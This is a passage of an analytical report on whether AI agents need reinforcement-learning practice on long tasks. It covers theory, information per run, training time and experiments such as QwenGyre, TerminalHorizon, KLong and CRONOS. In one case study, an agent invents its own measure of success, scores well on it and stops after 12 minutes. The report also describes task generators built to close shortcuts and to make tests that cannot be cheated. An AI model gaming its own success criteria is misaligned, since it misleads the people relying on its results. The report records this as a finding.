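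This result assumes that the total reward for a run can't exceed 1, however long the run is. Many earlier papers let each step earn up to 1, so longer runs can earn more in total, which makes them look harder. The result also assumes that the agent faces a limited number of situations, with the same rules at every step. A long run then revisits the same situations many times, and the algorithm can reuse what it recorded there to simulate strategies it hasn't tried.

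That is a poor description of a software project, where an agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. The number of runs required for the guarantee also grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of situations. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) later removed even the logarithm, but its guarantee requires far more runs. With ten situations and two possible actions, it requires at least on the order of 20^10, or ten trillion, runs if the unstated constant in the exponent is 1 or more. These theorems show that length alone needn't make learning difficult, but they provide no usable estimate for a language model.

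They also count runs rather than steps, and a run of 10,000 steps has 100 times as many steps as a run of 100. So even if the number of runs stays the same, the amount of experience grows in proportion to the length of each run, as in Cotra's formula. The theorem that long-horizon learning is "no more difficult" is therefore compatible with her conclusion that it takes more experience.

### When only the end gets a score

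In those theorems, the algorithm sees a reward after every step. A developer who scores only the finished project gives it much less feedback. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that learning from only a final score doesn't inherently require more data, if the recorded runs cover the relevant choices well enough.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that some gap remains between scoring whole runs and scoring every step. They studied algorithms that learn from a fixed collection of recorded runs. When each run has one score, the number of runs needed to come within, say, 5% of the highest possible total reward grows with H², where H is the number of steps in a run. The known lower limit with a score for every step grows only with H. (Ren and Xie give the figures as H⁴ and H³, because they measure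 the error in units of reward and the total reward can be as large as H.) With one score per run, doubling the length of a task would thus quadruple the number of runs instead of doubling it, and each run would also be twice as long.

These figures grow much faster than the logarithmic growth in Wang, Du and colleagues' result because each step here has its own situations, so nothing the algorithm learns at step 3 helps it at step 300. Real projects are somewhere between these two cases, because an agent's 300th edit is a new situation but calls for much the same skill as its third.

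H² applies when the final score is the sum of what the individual steps earned. If a run counts only when every stage succeeds, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially. For example, a lock might have 20 switches and open only when all 20 are in the right position. By Ren and Xie's bound, an algorithm learning from recorded random attempts marked only "open" or "closed" may need more than 260,000 of them to do reasonably well. With 40 switches, it may need about 275 billion. If somebody marked each switch right or wrong, one attempt would be enough, because the algorithm would only have to flip the wrong ones.

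An agent with good pretraining doesn't start from random attempts, so it usually won't face anything this bad. But how a developer scores a project still matters. Counting the tests a program passes gives an unfinished program some credit, while requiring it to pass all of them gives no credit for partial progress, as with the lock.

An agent can learn too little from a final score even when the task is short. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that choose their own attempts. They give a general method for which the number of runs needed grows with at most H³, where H is the number of steps in the task, under assumptions about how varied the reachable situations are. But they also construct a two-step problem where learning from a single final score requires exponentially more samples than learning from a score per step. The difficulty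 there comes from the number of features that determine the reward.

### How much information a run contains

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning offers a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss. If the agent passes with probability *p*, the average is

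information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. In the earlier example of a 100-stage project, the agent succeeded about once in 38,000 attempts, so an attempt yields about 0.0004 bits. Pretraining, by contrast, compares the model's prediction with a right answer at every token. A million-token run with one pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per million tokens, and a ten-million-token run provides at most a tenth of that rate.

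More detailed scores can make up for some of this. For Gotree, the program with some 40 commands that an agent rebuilt in 14 hours, a single pass-or-fail verdict gives at most 1 bit of information. The number of commands that work gives at most 5.4 bits, since it can take 41 values. A separate result for each command gives up to 40 bits, and training can attach each result to the part of the run that produced it. But none of these results measures whether the design makes it easy to add another command, which is the sort of thing long practice is supposed to teach.

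Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of the information in a page of text concerns the author's choice of words, whereas the verdict on a two-week project measures what the developer cares about. If Kokotajlo is right that long practice mainly teaches an agent when to use knowledge it already has, relatively few bits may be enough. Ord's figure is much more worrying for anyone who expects agents to learn entirely new skills from long runs.

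A run also contains far more information than its score. The agent reads thousands of error messages and test results, but training doesn't normally teach the model to predict them. A method that used them for training too would teach the model more per run.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match what a model gains from 100 times more computation while answering. Ord expected such increases in training to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Neither analysis separates long tasks from short ones. Kimi's training on million-token attempts suggests that companies still find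 the expense worthwhile.

### Waiting for the runs to finish

More computers let a developer run more attempts at once, but they can't make a single attempt finish much sooner, because each step depends on the one before. Updates to the model are sequential too, because each one changes the agent's behavior a little and the next should ideally use runs by the new version. If each of 1,000 updates has to wait for new runs, training takes about 7 days with 10-minute runs and about 19 years with one-week runs.

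An agent can do a lot of work in a week, though. If it worked as fast as Claude did when rebuilding gotree, it would take between 6 and 49 hours to finish one of Kokotajlo's tasks, which would take a person seven working weeks. A thousand successive updates would then take between eight months and five and a half years. Faster chips would shorten the part of each run in which the model generates text, but not the time spent on other steps, such as compiling a program that takes an hour to compile.

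Developers can also make fewer updates and use more runs for each. Hilton and colleagues found that longer horizons add noise. A larger batch of runs averages this noise out, and the runs in a batch can happen at the same time. With 50 updates instead of 1,000, training on week-long runs would take about a year. But past a certain size a larger batch adds little, because each update can change the model only so much based on how it behaved beforehand. Hilton and colleagues found that this size is smallest early in training.

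Another solution is asynchronous training, in which agents keep working while the developer updates the model. Updates don't have to wait for a complete set of new runs, but the finished runs come from older versions of the model. If runs lasted a week and the developer updated the model every hour, each run would begin with a version 168 updates older than the one it was used to train. The algorithm can correct for this by giving more weight to choices that the current model is more likely to make than the older one was, but the correction becomes unreliable as the difference between the versions grows.

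The limit on how far runs can lag behind the current model also limits how fast it can be trained. Suppose a developer makes four updates from one set of runs before starting the next set. The first update uses runs by the current version, and the fourth uses runs that are three updates old, so the average lag is 1.5 updates. With one-week runs, 1,000 updates would take 250 weeks, or nearly five years. That is much less than 19 years, but still longer than a company would want to wait for a model.

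### Training on runs of several hours

*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains its Qwen models on runs that last hours, take hundreds of steps and process up to about a million tokens. In the main test, an agent must build a whole software repository from a written specification. The agent makes 16 attempts at each task. Training compares their scores, so it can't use any attempt until the slowest has finished. With a model of 122 billion parameters, attempts took 1.93 hours on average, and the slowest of the 16 took 2.96 hours on average. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba's largest model at 2.4 trillion parameters, the slowest attempt took at least four hours on 61.1% of tasks.

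These delays leave expensive chips idle. If some chips only run agents and the rest only train the model, the training chips often have no work. If all of them alternate between the two jobs, most sit idle while the last few attempts finish. QwenGyre moves chips from running agents to training in small groups as attempts finish, then moves them back. Each switch takes less than ten seconds. QwenGyre can't pause an attempt, because the agents work inside Claude Code, a commercial harness that Alibaba's engineers treat as a black box. Instead, it redirects the agent's next request to chips that are still running the model.

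The largest model completed 48 updates in 75.4 hours this way, compared with 134.6 hours when the chips had fixed jobs and 91.5 hours when they all alternated. It averaged an update about every 1.6 hours, even though most tasks took more than four hours. At that pace, 1,000 updates would take a little over nine weeks. The model's score on NL2RepoBench, a benchmark of building repositories, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

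When an attempt ran out of time, the engineers scored whatever the agent had built, because counting it as a failure would have treated an almost finished repository like an empty one. This partial credit makes the task less like the lock with 20 switches, but it doesn't solve credit assignment. During a long run, the harness summarises old material and hands subtasks to other copies of the model, so a single attempt produces several records. Every record used in training gets the same credit, based on the attempt's final score. Training on up to five records per attempt gave better results than training on only the main one. It also worked as well as training on all of them and took a quarter less time.

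QwenGyre shows that runs of several hours are now practical for a large company. It is much weaker evidence about runs of several weeks, because the attempts had a time limit and the lag averaged only 1 or 1.5 updates in the tests that report it. The six-point gain also doesn't show whether long tasks were necessary, because nobody gave the same model an equal amount of training on short ones.

The figures do help to judge Kokotajlo's mixture, which includes a hundred million long tasks. In one test with the smaller model, QwenGyre completed 12 updates, using 6,144 attempts, in about 16 hours on 32 servers. A hundred million attempts of that length would take the same servers about 30 years. Kokotajlo's tasks would last perhaps 3 to 25 times as long, but a thousand times as many servers could finish them in one to nine months. A larger model would need more computation. This much long practice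 therefore looks affordable for a very rich company, if it can do nearly all of it in parallel. If the training had only 1,000 updates, each would have to use 100,000 long runs, far more than the 512 in QwenGyre's updates.

### Where long tasks come from

To run attempts in parallel, a developer needs tasks that many agents can start from the same point. Dwarkesh Patel calls such tasks "grindable" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, and thinks this matters as much as having a checkable result. His evidence is that agents have learned to operate a computer through its screen much more slowly than they have learned to program. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, but programming tasks are easier to copy. Patel acknowledges other possible causes, such as the smaller amount of good visual data in pretraining and how quickly video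 fills up a model's input.

The problem is clearest in training that compares each attempt with the average of other attempts at the same task. If an agent advises a candidate who wins an election, the developer can't rerun the election with the same candidate and voters, so it can't tell whether the advice helped or the candidate would have won anyway. Some methods train a second model to predict how well an attempt should go and use that prediction in place of the average. But the second model also has to learn from examples, and a developer who waits two years for each election will have few of them.

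In business, court cases and politics, the world also changes in the meantime. By the time an agent learns how its strategy worked out, its competitors may have adapted to it. Patel notes that learning in environments that change and can't be reset is a well-known unsolved problem.

Even for software, somebody has to produce the tasks. If each task gets 16 attempts, Kokotajlo's hundred million runs require 6.25 million different projects, each with a specification, a working environment and tests that can't be cheated. If an engineer needed one day to prepare each project, this would take about 25,000 years of work. Agents can do most of it instead, as they do for DeepSeek, but errors are harder to find in a two-week project than in a ten-minute bug fix, and a faulty test wastes 16 long runs. Patel points out that agents get long programming practice by rebuilding complex applications, and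 that other agents can then practise office work in the copies.

Running an environment also costs something. Hilton and colleagues express the cost of each step in an environment as the size of a model that would cost the same to run, N_e. With a model of size N and E steps, the total cost is proportional to

(N + N_e) × E

If the environment costs much more to run per step than the model does, a smaller model saves almost nothing, and it usually needs more steps to learn the same thing. A developer whose tasks involve slow simulations or real laboratory equipment should therefore use a large model and try to make it learn as much as possible from each step.

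### Learning from records of real work

Companies that sell agents already have records of enormous amounts of real work, including jobs that nobody could set up as an exercise. The simplest way to use them is imitation, which avoids most of the problems with scores, because the record contains a right answer for every action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that the number of expert runs required needn't grow with their length. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the difference between the imitator's runs and the expert's is at most

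2 × log(M/δ) / n

where *n* is the number of recorded runs, M is the number of strategies the imitator might be choosing from, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The difference here is the squared Hellinger distance, a standard way to compare probabilities. H appears nowhere in the formula, though it can come back indirectly if longer tasks require a wider choice of strategies.

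This gives some support to the view that agents need long runs in their training material but don't need to do them themselves. A few thousand good records of two-week projects might teach an agent much of what it needs. But the guarantee is only that the agent will be as good as the expert it imitates. Most of a company's records are of its own agents, often doing jobs badly, and an agent trained to imitate them would learn the mistakes along with the successes.

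If each record has a score, an algorithm can do better than the agents it learns from. Comparisons can often replace scores. Ren and Xie show that if users only say which of two runs they prefer, the amount of data needed grows with task length in much the same way. The records still have to contain the right choices often enough. Suppose the best possible agent would abandon its design at a certain point in one project out of ten, and the recorded agents do so in one out of a thousand. Ren and Xie's guarantee then requires about 100 times as many records as it would if the two rates were equal. The skills that agents most lack are therefore the hardest to learn from records of their past work.

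DeepSeek avoids this by turning difficult user sessions into new training tasks, so the new agent can make its own attempts and try choices that no earlier agent made. This works when the developer can restore the files as they were at the start of the job. But if the job depended on a customer's response to a proposal, the developer knows only how the customer answered the original one.

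## Training experiments that compare short and long practice

Long practice is worthwhile only if it teaches agents something they wouldn't learn from the same amount of short practice. Researchers have trained several agents on longer tasks than usual, and nearly all of them improved. That alone is weak evidence that the length of the tasks mattered, because good training material of almost any kind makes a model better.

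### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A developer could compare short and long practice by dividing each of a thousand forty-hour software projects into forty one-hour parts. One copy of a model would train on the whole projects. Another would train on the 40,000 parts, starting each one from files in which the earlier parts are already finished. Both copies would begin with the same weights, work on the same material, use about the same amount of computation and get a score for every part, so only the length of the runs would differ. The developer would then test both copies on new projects, as wholes and part by part.

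If both copies do equally well on whole projects, the long runs added nothing. But if the copy trained on parts does worse on whole projects and just as well on separate parts, the other copy learned something from the long runs that practice on parts did not provide. The developer could also train a third copy on the parts and just ten whole projects, to test Kokotajlo's view that a little long practice is enough.

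The starting files could spoil this experiment. If an expert wrote them, the copy trained on parts would never have to deal with its own bad decisions, so the two copies would face different problems as well as runs of different lengths. If the model wrote them, the developer would still have to generate long runs, though not train on them. The experiment would also mix the effect of length with the effect of more feedback if each whole project got a single score at the end and its parts got forty.

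Researchers have already held task content fixed when testing agents. For *HandsOffBench*, Chua (2026) collected 32 everyday projects from people with varied backgrounds and rebuilt them in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Agents did some subtasks both separately and as part of whole projects, and they did substantially worse within the projects under identical scoring. The best model fully completed 38.5% of subtasks with a good harness, and no agent finished a whole project.

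HandsOffBench involves no training, but a developer could measure the same gap before and after training:

gap = success on parts alone − success on the same parts inside projects

Short practice should raise both success rates. If long practice teaches skills that short practice doesn't, it should also shrink the gap more than short practice that costs the same. The gap would shrink somewhat in either case, because a more reliable agent passes fewer errors on to later parts. The fairest comparison would therefore be between two agents that do equally well on the parts alone.

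### Imitating longer runs

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) created long tasks for agents that work through the command line. Their software turns a professional problem into a set of files, instructions and tests, then has a separate agent attempt it. If that agent can succeed without doing the intended work, the software rebuilds the task. For example, if the task is to write a function, but the files already contain it and the agent only has to change one number, the software would remove the function. The software also extends finished tasks by adding requirements that depend on earlier results.

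This produced 1,535 tasks, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each one twice. Zou and colleagues kept 2,852 of its runs and trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to imitate them. These runs averaged 52.8 turns. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted samples from nine other collections of command-line tasks, its runs averaged between 3.9 and 15.6 turns, depending on the collection.

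The trained model, TerminalHorizon-27B, improved on all 12 benchmarks that the researchers used. These are some of its scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 41.6 | 55.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| AutomationBench | Business automation | 5.5 | 17.2 |
| VitaBench | Services across several areas | 20.5 | 31.8 |
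| τ²-bench Retail | Customer service | 84.9 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96.3 | 97.3 |

Part of this improvement probably has little to do with length. A school mathematics problem doesn't require an agent to keep track of days of work, yet the model got slightly better at those too. It may have picked up some general problem-solving skill from a stronger teacher. (The AIME gain is small in absolute terms, about two questions out of 30.)

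Zou and colleagues emphasise a comparison between their model and Terminal-Universe-27B, which started from the same base model and used the same harness. Terminal-Universe-27B trained on 32,000 runs, more than ten times as many, but scored 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, three points lower. The researchers take this as a sign that long experience is an efficient way to learn. But their measurements of run length don't include Terminal-Universe, so its runs may not have been shorter. The three-point difference is also small, equal to two or three tasks on a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89.

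A model called RST-27B is a better comparison. It also started from Qwen3.5-27B and used the same harness, but trained on 327,200 runs and scored 49.4%. The teacher took 10.8 turns on average to do tasks from RST-27B's collection. If the training runs were about that long, RST-27B imitated roughly 3.5 million turns, 23 times as many as TerminalHorizon-27B, and still scored 6.4 points lower. The amount of training therefore can't explain TerminalHorizon's advantage. Better tasks, a better teacher or stricter selection of runs could still explain it. For example, removing shortcuts from tasks would presumably make short tasks more useful too.

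The other experiments in the paper don't separate length from quality either. Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to about 3,000 helped, with no sign of levelling off, and the same training improved two larger models by 13 and 15 points. The researchers could run a much better test with their existing software, which produces many tasks in both an original and an extended version. They could train one model on the originals and another on the extensions, with the same total number of turns. The goals, the teacher and the selection of runs would be nearly the same for both.

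Zou and colleagues also gave agents 12 hours for each of several research problems. One was to combine three-dimensional scans taken from different viewpoints. The original model invented its own measure of success, scored well on it and stopped after 12 minutes. TerminalHorizon-27B kept experimenting. It checked its method by leaving out one viewpoint at a time, found that the method missed parts of the scene, and improved it. Its hidden score was 27% higher.

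Nine out of ten training runs had 98 turns or fewer, so most were shorter than the hundreds of steps that count as "long" here. If results like this are typical, habits such as checking one's own measure of success can carry over from medium-length runs to much longer work. But the evidence is only a handful of case studies, and a harness that blocked submissions for the first few hours might also have kept the original model working.

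### Practising for hours

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used much longer runs. The agent has to reproduce a machine learning paper by reading it, writing the code and running the experiments, which can take about 12 hours. A second model grades the result against a detailed list of requirements. The main test, PaperBench, contains 20 papers.

To get training examples, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work on thousands of similar tasks and kept the better runs. The 106-billion-parameter model they trained couldn't process a whole run at once, so they cut each run into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the instructions and the part of the run in which Claude read the paper.

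After this imitation, the model practised by reinforcement learning. Full attempts would have taken too long, so the researchers stopped each one after two hours and graded what the agent had built. They later raised the limit to four hours, then six.

| Stage of training | Average PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General training in coding, mathematics, search and common knowledge | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long runs, cut into pieces | 55.9 |
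| Reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. After the imitation stage, the agent worked for an average of 733 turns and almost nine hours per paper, up from 115 turns and an hour and a half. This gives some support to the mildest claim about long practice, that training material has to contain long runs, whoever produced them. However, the imitation stage also introduced a new subject, reproducing papers, and short exercises in it, such as implementing one method or repairing one failed experiment, might have produced much of the same gain.

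Some of the gain may also have come from working longer. The researchers' harness prevents the agent from ending a task early, which suggests that agents had been giving up too soon. The researchers could have measured this effect by keeping the original model working for nine hours too.

No training example contained a whole run. For each action, the model saw the instructions, the paper and a recent stretch of work, yet it still learned to keep going for hundreds of turns. Developers may therefore be able to teach long work less expensively by training on pieces of long records, at least when the agent doesn't need most of what happened between the start of the run and the recent stretch.

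In reinforcement learning, the score rose by 1.4 points with the two-hour limit, by another 1.4 with the four-hour limit and by 3.9 with the six-hour limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that longer limits help the agent handle delayed rewards. But the model went through these stages in order, so by the six-hour stage it had also received the most training. Their ablation doesn't include a model that spent the same additional computation on more two-hour attempts. Scores on individual papers ranged from 36 to 82, so differences of one or two points in the average could easily be due to chance.

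Reinforcement learning on papers did little for other kinds of work:

| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 304 of 500 | 314 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work) | 7 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| SEC-bench (software security) | 15 of 300 | 23 of 300 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning competitions, above the median or better) | 5 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

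All four results differ in the same direction, but each difference is small enough to be chance. The agent passed the median in three machine learning competitions where it hadn't before, and fell short in two where it had. Both columns of the table are for a model that had already been trained to imitate long runs, so the table doesn't show how much that imitation helped with other work. If the training had taught a general skill at managing long projects, the gains on MLE-bench should have been larger, since its runs are about as long as those on PaperBench.

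### Testing short practice on longer tasks

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,170 training tasks as long. A fast commercial model's median attempt took 12.4 minutes, about six times as long as on tasks in earlier collections. But long work in this report means work that takes hours, and agents in training could use their tools at most 64 times per attempt. The project is therefore better evidence about whether fairly short practice carries over to longer work.

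To make a task, a program first generates a complete and correct set of data, such as the customers, products and sales of a retailer. It turns the data into files and then damages them in known ways, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. The agent has to repair the damage and build a clean database. Because the program knows the correct result of every stage, it can measure how far the agent has got:

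reward = (1 if the agent passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × progress

The progress score runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the final state of the files. In one group of eight attempts, two agents submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of room in their input, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. A pass-or-fail score would have given all eight zero, so there would have been no differences in score to train on.

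The researchers trained two models, with 27 billion and 320 billion parameters, and tested both on tasks from Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 that would each take an expert about eight hours. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev-27B | Terminal-Bench 3.0 (22 tasks) | 9 | 14 |
| Tev-27B | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (18 tasks) | 4 | 10 |
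| Tev-320B | Terminal-Bench 3.0 (22 tasks) | 20 | 27 |
| Tev-320B | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (18 tasks) | 29 | 37 |

Practicing for about 15 minutes at a time appears to have improved agents' performance on day-long jobs. They still fell well short of the best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5, which succeeded in just over half of its attempts on both tests. The gains were also uneven. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the smaller model's score rose from 0% to 19% on machine learning tasks but fell from 17% to 15% on software tasks.

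The training tasks are measured in agent time and the test tasks in human time, so the difference in length may be smaller than it looks. At the speeds estimated for the agent that rebuilt gotree, 12.4 minutes of agent work would take a person between one and ten hours. That could make the training tasks almost as long as the test tasks, although nobody has timed people on the training tasks.

The larger model's results suggest how short practice might help with long tasks. When it had five attempts at each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, it solved 56% of them at least once, both before and after training. Hu and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. Making fewer small errors would have this effect. The results are weaker evidence that short practice can teach a skill that matters only in long work.

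The researchers also varied the quality of the training while keeping its length roughly constant. They used a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model and 264 of the easier tasks. They measured the model's average score on computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam.

| Training | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Original tasks, scored for progress and passing | 0.29 |
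| Original tasks, scored only for passing | 0.25 |
| Original tasks, with tests that a language model wrote from the files the agent sees | 0.24 |
| Tasks and tests written entirely by a language model | 0.23 |

Training on the same tasks had no measurable benefit when the agent received only a pass or a fail. With the language model's tests, 88% of groups provided nothing to learn from. These differences are small. The share of tasks the agent solved within five attempts rose only from 0.06 to 0.11, which looks like one additional task. Even so, the experiment shows why it is risky to attribute a gain to longer tasks when scoring improved at the same time.

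We can't learn much about length by comparing Tev with TerminalHorizon either. Both projects trained models with 27 billion parameters, but Hu and colleagues started from a newer one, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 76% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before training and 79% afterwards. The older model that Zou and colleagues used went from 47% to 61%. The choice of starting model probably mattered more than either kind of practice, and the harnesses also differed.

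### Working without a fresh start

An agent can also work for a long time on a series of small jobs, starting each one with whatever the last one left behind. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated robot arms in *CRONOS*. They used reinforcement learning to train two existing models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, to put a named object in a named place within 80 steps. A simulator usually puts everything back in order before the next task. Wu and colleagues also tried resetting only after every 4 or 32 tasks, and little else differed between the training runs.

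At first, fewer resets made learning much worse:

| Tasks between resets | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 37% | 25% |
| 32 | 0% | 2% |

The robots gradually pushed objects out of reach or off the table. Every attempt then failed, so the robots had nothing to learn from until the next reset. The arm also began tasks in positions that were rare in its earlier training. Returning just the arm to its usual position between tasks raised SpatialVLA's success by 25 points when resets came every 4 tasks and by 10 points when they came every 32. With resets every 32 tasks, also resetting the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised success from 14% to 64%. Longer uninterrupted practice therefore helped only once the researchers had dealt with states the robot couldn't recover from.

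The researchers then returned the arm to its usual position after every task and compared robots whose scenes were reset after each task with robots whose scenes were reset after every four. Both groups trained for 2.9 million steps. In the test, each robot had to do four tasks in a row without a reset, starting with objects crowded together.

The two groups did about equally well on the first task. On the second task in practised sequences, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training with fewer resets and 26% after ordinary training. SpatialVLA's rates were 33% and 18%. By the fourth task, training with fewer resets nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's. The pattern was similar for new sequences.

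The models, the tasks and the amount of practice were the same, so this is unusually good evidence that uninterrupted practice can help. But the robots with fewer resets also practised with a wider variety of starting positions, because they kept leaving objects in new places. They also did better on single tasks in crowded scenes, where SpatialVLA succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 55% after ordinary training. If variety explains the whole benefit, a developer could get the same benefit from short practice by scattering the objects before each task. None of these tasks required the robot to plan ahead or remember earlier decisions.

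*Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes *No Reset*, a paper in which Romain Froger and colleagues turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks where the conversation, files and earlier mistakes carry over. Language-model agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable on these sequences. Reinforcement learning on such sequences made them more reliable, and the improvement extended to types of tasks they hadn't trained on.

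This would be strong evidence for long practice if agents trained on the same tasks separately, with the same amount of computation, improved less. Voss gives no scores and doesn't say how much training any comparison agents received, so the effect's size and cause are hard to judge.

Qin and colleagues found that agents working on closely related problems started faster when they kept their earlier work. Even so, four of the five agents were less reliable when they kept it, producing fewer valid solutions. A long history probably helps an agent when much of it applies to the next task and hinders it otherwise.

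Agents might learn to manage their own history if training rewarded them for it. Chen (2026) proposes reinforcement learning on long sequences in which the agent alternates between solving a task and updating its notes about the environment. The individual tasks wouldn't have to be long. Separate short tasks don't reward careful notes, but a sequence of them could if the notes carried over from one task to the next.

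### Own experience and demonstrations

Some supporters of long practice think agents have to do the long runs themselves instead of imitating others. The paper-reproducing agent learned first by imitation, which added 17.3 points, and then by its own practice, which added another 6.7. The researchers didn't compare the two methods with equal amounts of computation. Practice might have added much more if it had come first, or it might have failed completely because the agent wasn't yet good enough to earn useful scores.

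The finished agent averaged 62.6 points on PaperBench, below its teacher's 69.8, but it beat the teacher on 8 of the 20 papers. It may have discovered better methods through its own practice, but the wins could also be due to luck or to imitating only the teacher's better runs.

In an experiment at MIT, researchers put 13 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated desert island for 30 hours with no particular goal, according to UA.News' *AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration*. Six of the agents discovered that a block goes farther if they release it while jumping. When later given specific tasks, such as moving as many objects as possible to the island's highest peak, the agents generally did better than identical models that had never been on the island.

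Such an agent can learn facts about its surroundings that the people who built its model don't know. But the explorers were compared with agents that had no experience of the island. The researchers could test whether an agent needs its own experience by giving a new agent written notes from one of the explorers. If it did as well as the explorers, the notes would be enough. The news report doesn't mention any change to the model's weights, so the result bears more directly on learning after release than on training.

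The table lists what differed between the agents in each comparison and what we can infer from the results.

| Study | What varied | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chua | Whether agents did subtasks alone or inside projects, without training | Agents do worse on the same work inside a long project |
| Zou and colleagues | Run length, along with the tasks and possibly the teacher | Imitating good runs of about 50 turns helps, but length may not be the reason |
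| Liu and colleagues, imitation | Length of runs and subject matter | Pieces of long runs can teach an agent to work for hours on similar tasks |
| Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Time limit and total amount of practice | More practice helps after imitation, but more two-hour attempts might have done as well |
| Hu and colleagues, main test | Whether the model had the additional training | Fairly short practice can improve success on tasks that take an expert eight hours |
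| Hu and colleagues, smaller model | How the tasks were made and scored | Good scoring matters even when tasks are no longer |
| Wu and colleagues | Number of resets, and with it the variety of starting positions | Uninterrupted practice can help robots with later tasks, perhaps because of the variety |
| Froger and colleagues, as Voss reports | Whether agents trained on sequences of tasks | Such training may make agents more reliable, by an unknown amount |
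| MIT study, as UA.News reports | Whether agents had explored the simulated world | Experience of a particular world helps there, whether or not it has to be the agent's own |

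## What the progress of leading models shows

In those experiments, researchers chose what the agents practised and then measured the effect. Outsiders know little about how the leading commercial models were trained, but they can measure how long a task each new model can handle and try to infer what kind of training is responsible.

### METR's record

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its later estimate for the whole period is almost the same, at 196 days, but it found much faster growth recently, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The time horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

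| Model | Date | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

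(All but the last of these figures date from January 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March, so its current estimates for the older models differ somewhat.)

The growth rate depends on which tasks METR uses. Since 2024, the doubling time has been 89 days on its current set of tasks and 109 days on its earlier set of 170. Moving to the current set raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend steeper. But growth sped up on both sets, so the choice of tasks can't fully explain the speedup.

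The estimate for Mythos Preview is at the edge of what METR could measure. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so one task that happens to suit the model can change the success rate on those five by 20 percentage points. For most of the long tasks, METR also had to rely on estimates of how long people would need. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the task set as "nearly saturated".

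Other estimates for Mythos Preview were higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours, to an estimate of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It also cites Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to establish a success rate.

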